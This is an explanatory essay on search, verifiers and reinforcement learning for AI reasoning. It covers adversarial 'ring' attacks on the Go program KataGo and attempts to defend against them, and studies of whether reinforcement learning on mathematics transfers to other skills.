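Search also needs a world model and a verifier, and most tasks have neither. To search over possible letters to a landlord, a program would have to predict the landlord's reply to each draft and judge whether the outcome was good. Verifiers take work to build even for exam-style questions. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 92,000 checkable problems in six domains. They could compare mathematics answers with a key and run programs on test cases, but for science they needed another language model to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference answer. That judge was less reliable, so they filtered the science questions more strictly. After this and the other filters,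 3,600 of 232,000 science questions remained.

A search's findings are lost when the problem ends, unless someone distils them into the model. KataGo can run ten million simulations for one move, taking over an hour, and start the next game with the same weights. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot using one trick. A human opponent would probably have caught on after a few losses. AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning does change the weights, but only in a copy of the network trained on a single problem and its variants.

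When training does make a discovery permanent, it changes weights that all the model's skills share. Unless the developers include other tasks in the training, nothing penalises the model for getting worse at them. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking Barriers* that one 7-billion-parameter model gained 30 percentage points in programming, the domain it was trained on, and lost 23 points elsewhere. In a milder version of the problem, earlier training on other tasks made Gato worse at learning Boxing.

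### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Wang and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. The programs played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves, whereas a program in self-play learns from both sides of its games. Their tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could find lines in which KataGo would make mistakes, even if those lines were bad against any other opponent.

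One attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then added a rule about when KataGo may pass, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The team then trained another attacker against KataGo with that rule in place. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's value function typically puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

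Without search, KataGo lost every game to this attacker. With 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of games. With ten million, it still lost 72%. The team played only 50 games at that setting, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%. Search probably helps so little because it relies on the value function to judge the position at the end of each branch. It can reveal the danger only once some branches reach the capture.

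The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. Its method is simple enough that the Go expert learned it from the attacker's games and won even after giving the KataGo bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

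### Attempts to defend Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that ran only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against the same version running 4,096 simulations per move.

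In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, the team trained a new Go program with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas, and the team wanted to know whether this was why KataGo misjudged large rings. Each attacker in the table had trained against the program it faced.

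| Program attacked | Type of attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
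| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from recapturing.

The defences worked well against attacks the programs had already trained on. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo beat the previous attacker in over 95% of games when it had enough search. The nine rounds also made new attacks harder, since the separately trained attacker rarely won once KataGo ran 4,096 simulations. But no defence held against every new attacker, and most of the successful ones still used a ring. People see rings of different shapes as the same problem, and even a novice can learn to avoid it. The networks seem to have learned to handle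 particular shapes but not rings in general.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because the transformer had it too. In self-play, a program only faces an opponent that plays the way it does. The researchers suggest training against many more attacks, training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program as people attack it. They had not tested whether any of these would be enough.

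How much a flawed value function matters depends on the domain. When KataGo's value function is badly wrong, KataGo loses the game. A theorem prover with an equally bad value function would waste its search and return no proof rather than a false one, because Lean would reject a false proof. Go also has an opponent who benefits from finding the flaw, while most mathematical problems have no opponent.

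### The case for wider gains

Hassabis told Patel in 2024 that when large models improve at coding, "that can actually improve their general reasoning". He compared this with how people learn, though he conceded that people who practise chess or creative writing mostly get better at that one activity. He gave no measurements in the interview.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, first author on the AlphaGo paper, and Richard Sutton, who wrote the "bitter lesson", predict that a new generation of agents will "acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience". Today's models learn mostly from text that people wrote, which cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn from months or years of continuous interaction with the world. Their rewards would be "grounded", or based on the measured effects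 of an action instead of a person's opinion of it. For example, a health assistant could follow someone's sleep for months and revise its advice, and a scientific agent could plan experiments and learn from the results. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton date the start of this era to AlphaProof in 2024.

If Silver and Sutton are right, it hardly matters that skill at Go does not carry over to medicine, because a system could learn medicine by practising it, with patients' test results as the reward instead of a game score. The same learning method would work wherever results can be measured, and a single model could accumulate all the skills. The need for a language model to act as judge limited tree search over ordinary language, and rewards based on measured results would also remove that need.

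AlphaProof is a very favourable example because Lean verifies proofs quickly and reliably. A sleep record used to judge sleep advice arrives only once a night, depends on much besides the advice, and measures only part of what the person wants. Grounded rewards could therefore extend this kind of learning to many more domains, but progress would probably be much slower than in mathematics.

### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

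Several teams have tested Hassabis's idea by training a model on one kind of checkable problem and measuring its performance on others. None of these experiments used tree search, but they show how rewards from one domain affect a general model.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer, and the other by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives accuracy in per cent on some of their tests.

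| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medicine (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |

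Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every other skill in the table at least slightly. Imitation improved mathematics nearly as much but badly damaged several other skills, perhaps partly because it changed the model's behavior on all tasks. When asked to write a resignation email, the model trained by imitation filled its output with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical argument.

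Distilling search results into a general model could cause the same problem, because distillation is also a form of imitation. The damage might be smaller if the model itself guided the search, since the solutions would resemble what it already writes. Huan and colleagues trained on solutions from a different model, so their experiment does not test this.

Hu and colleagues found much less transfer. They tested 18 publicly available models on 16 benchmarks, comparing each model before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. The team also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems, and did the same separately with code and with fields such as law, finance and medicine. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped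 much with law, finance or medicine. Training on those fields did help with mathematics and code.

The two studies started from different kinds of models, which may explain part of their disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a model that had only learned to predict text. Such a model often fails because it rambles or gives its answer in the wrong form, and almost any training can correct that. Hu and colleagues selected models that could already follow basic instructions, so they had less to gain from this correction. The jump in planning from 10.7% to 65.4% after training on mathematics is easier to believe if much of it came from fixing these failures.

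*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a further hint. The researchers trained the raw 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one of four domains at a time, then tested it on all four. One domain is logic, with problems about an island where some people always tell the truth and the others always lie.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
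|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

The science questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored far below that before training on mathematics and was still below it afterward. Some of its improvement in science may therefore come from how it wrote its answers.

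In the table, every kind of training improved mathematics by about 20 points, but only training on logic problems made the model good at logic. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training included few such logic problems but a great deal of mathematics, which the model needed only a little more training to use. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, code and science benefited from training on other domains, while logic, predicting the output of programs, and reading tables improved mostly through training on those same tasks. Cheng and colleagues continued each run until its accuracy levelled off, which makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects models learning the answer format. But neither team measured how much of each domain the models' earlier training included.

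The order of training also mattered. In separate runs by Yang and colleagues, a model trained on science scored 38.3% in science, but after further training on mathematics its science score fell to 25.4%. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 40.8%.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares rewards from a verifier with rewards from a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier did. But with a verifier, improvement on open-ended tasks, which have no checkable answer, soon levelled off, whatever kind of request the model trained on. This is evidence against the hope that training in a few domains with good verifiers could improve a general model everywhere.

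### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt on each of 100 problems, and training raises this to 60% on 70 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the original model solves 2 on average and the trained one 42. The original model moves ahead at about 60 attempts, and with 256 it solves about 99 problems while the trained one solves 70.

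Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The original models already assigned reasonable probabilities to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning they studied added no fundamentally new reasoning and made some solutions harder to reach.

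Lucky guesses could distort this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The team therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of six clear cases from the AIME.

Other results suggest that the limit is not universal. After training, Cheng and colleagues' models solved logic-grid puzzles that the original models did not solve even with many attempts. Such puzzles are probably rare in the text models are first trained on, which may leave more for reinforcement learning to teach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that three families of models improved at both 1 and 256 attempts. Its method gives the model a teacher's guidance on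 problems near or beyond the model's limit, then uses reinforcement learning to make the new skill reliable. This result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' position, since they also found that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger teacher.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) examines this question together with transfer. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, with no mathematics, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of hard mathematics problems it could solve rose from 16% to 36%. The model had already learned to follow instructions, so a better answer format is a less likely explanation for the gain than in the experiments with raw models. But the team had to add a bonus for unusual correct solutions, because reinforcement learning otherwise reduced the variety of the model's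 reasoning.

The dispute matters less when there is a reliable verifier, because a program can make hundreds of attempts and keep one that passes. Without a verifier, there is no reliable way to pick out the correct attempt, so raising a model's success rate from 2% to 60% is a real improvement even if the model has learned nothing new.

This is also relevant to Legg's argument for search. The models in these experiments learned from complete answers they had sampled, without a search like AlphaGo Zero's to make them try unlikely steps. Tree search could help by reaching solutions that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, but none of these experiments tested that.

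### What better general models could change

Damage to other skills looks like the easiest of the four mechanisms to remove. When Yang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, science and logic together, it scored 80.4%, 40.0% and 95.4%. Three models each trained on one of these domains scored 82.8%, 38.3% and 88.1%. Developers can also keep what a search finds by training on it, if they have enough computation. But, as KataGo's history shows, a model may learn the particular case without learning the general lesson.

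A general model could also replace the single-purpose value function, because it can take the goal as part of its input. Someone could ask it which of two Go positions would teach a beginner more, without training a new network. Such ratings help search only if they are accurate, and Gemini's ratings of unfinished proofs in AlphaProof Nexus were often inaccurate. Developers also need some tasks with known outcomes to check the ratings against.

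Better models should predict more of the world, perhaps including how a landlord will reply to a letter. They can also write test cases and translate mathematical problems into Lean, which makes some unverifiable tasks verifiable. But no model can remove the delays and disagreements about goals that make diets and management decisions hard to verify. Progress on such tasks would have to come from human judgments or from skills learned on other tasks. So far, training on verifiable problems has carried over much better to mathematics than to open-ended work.
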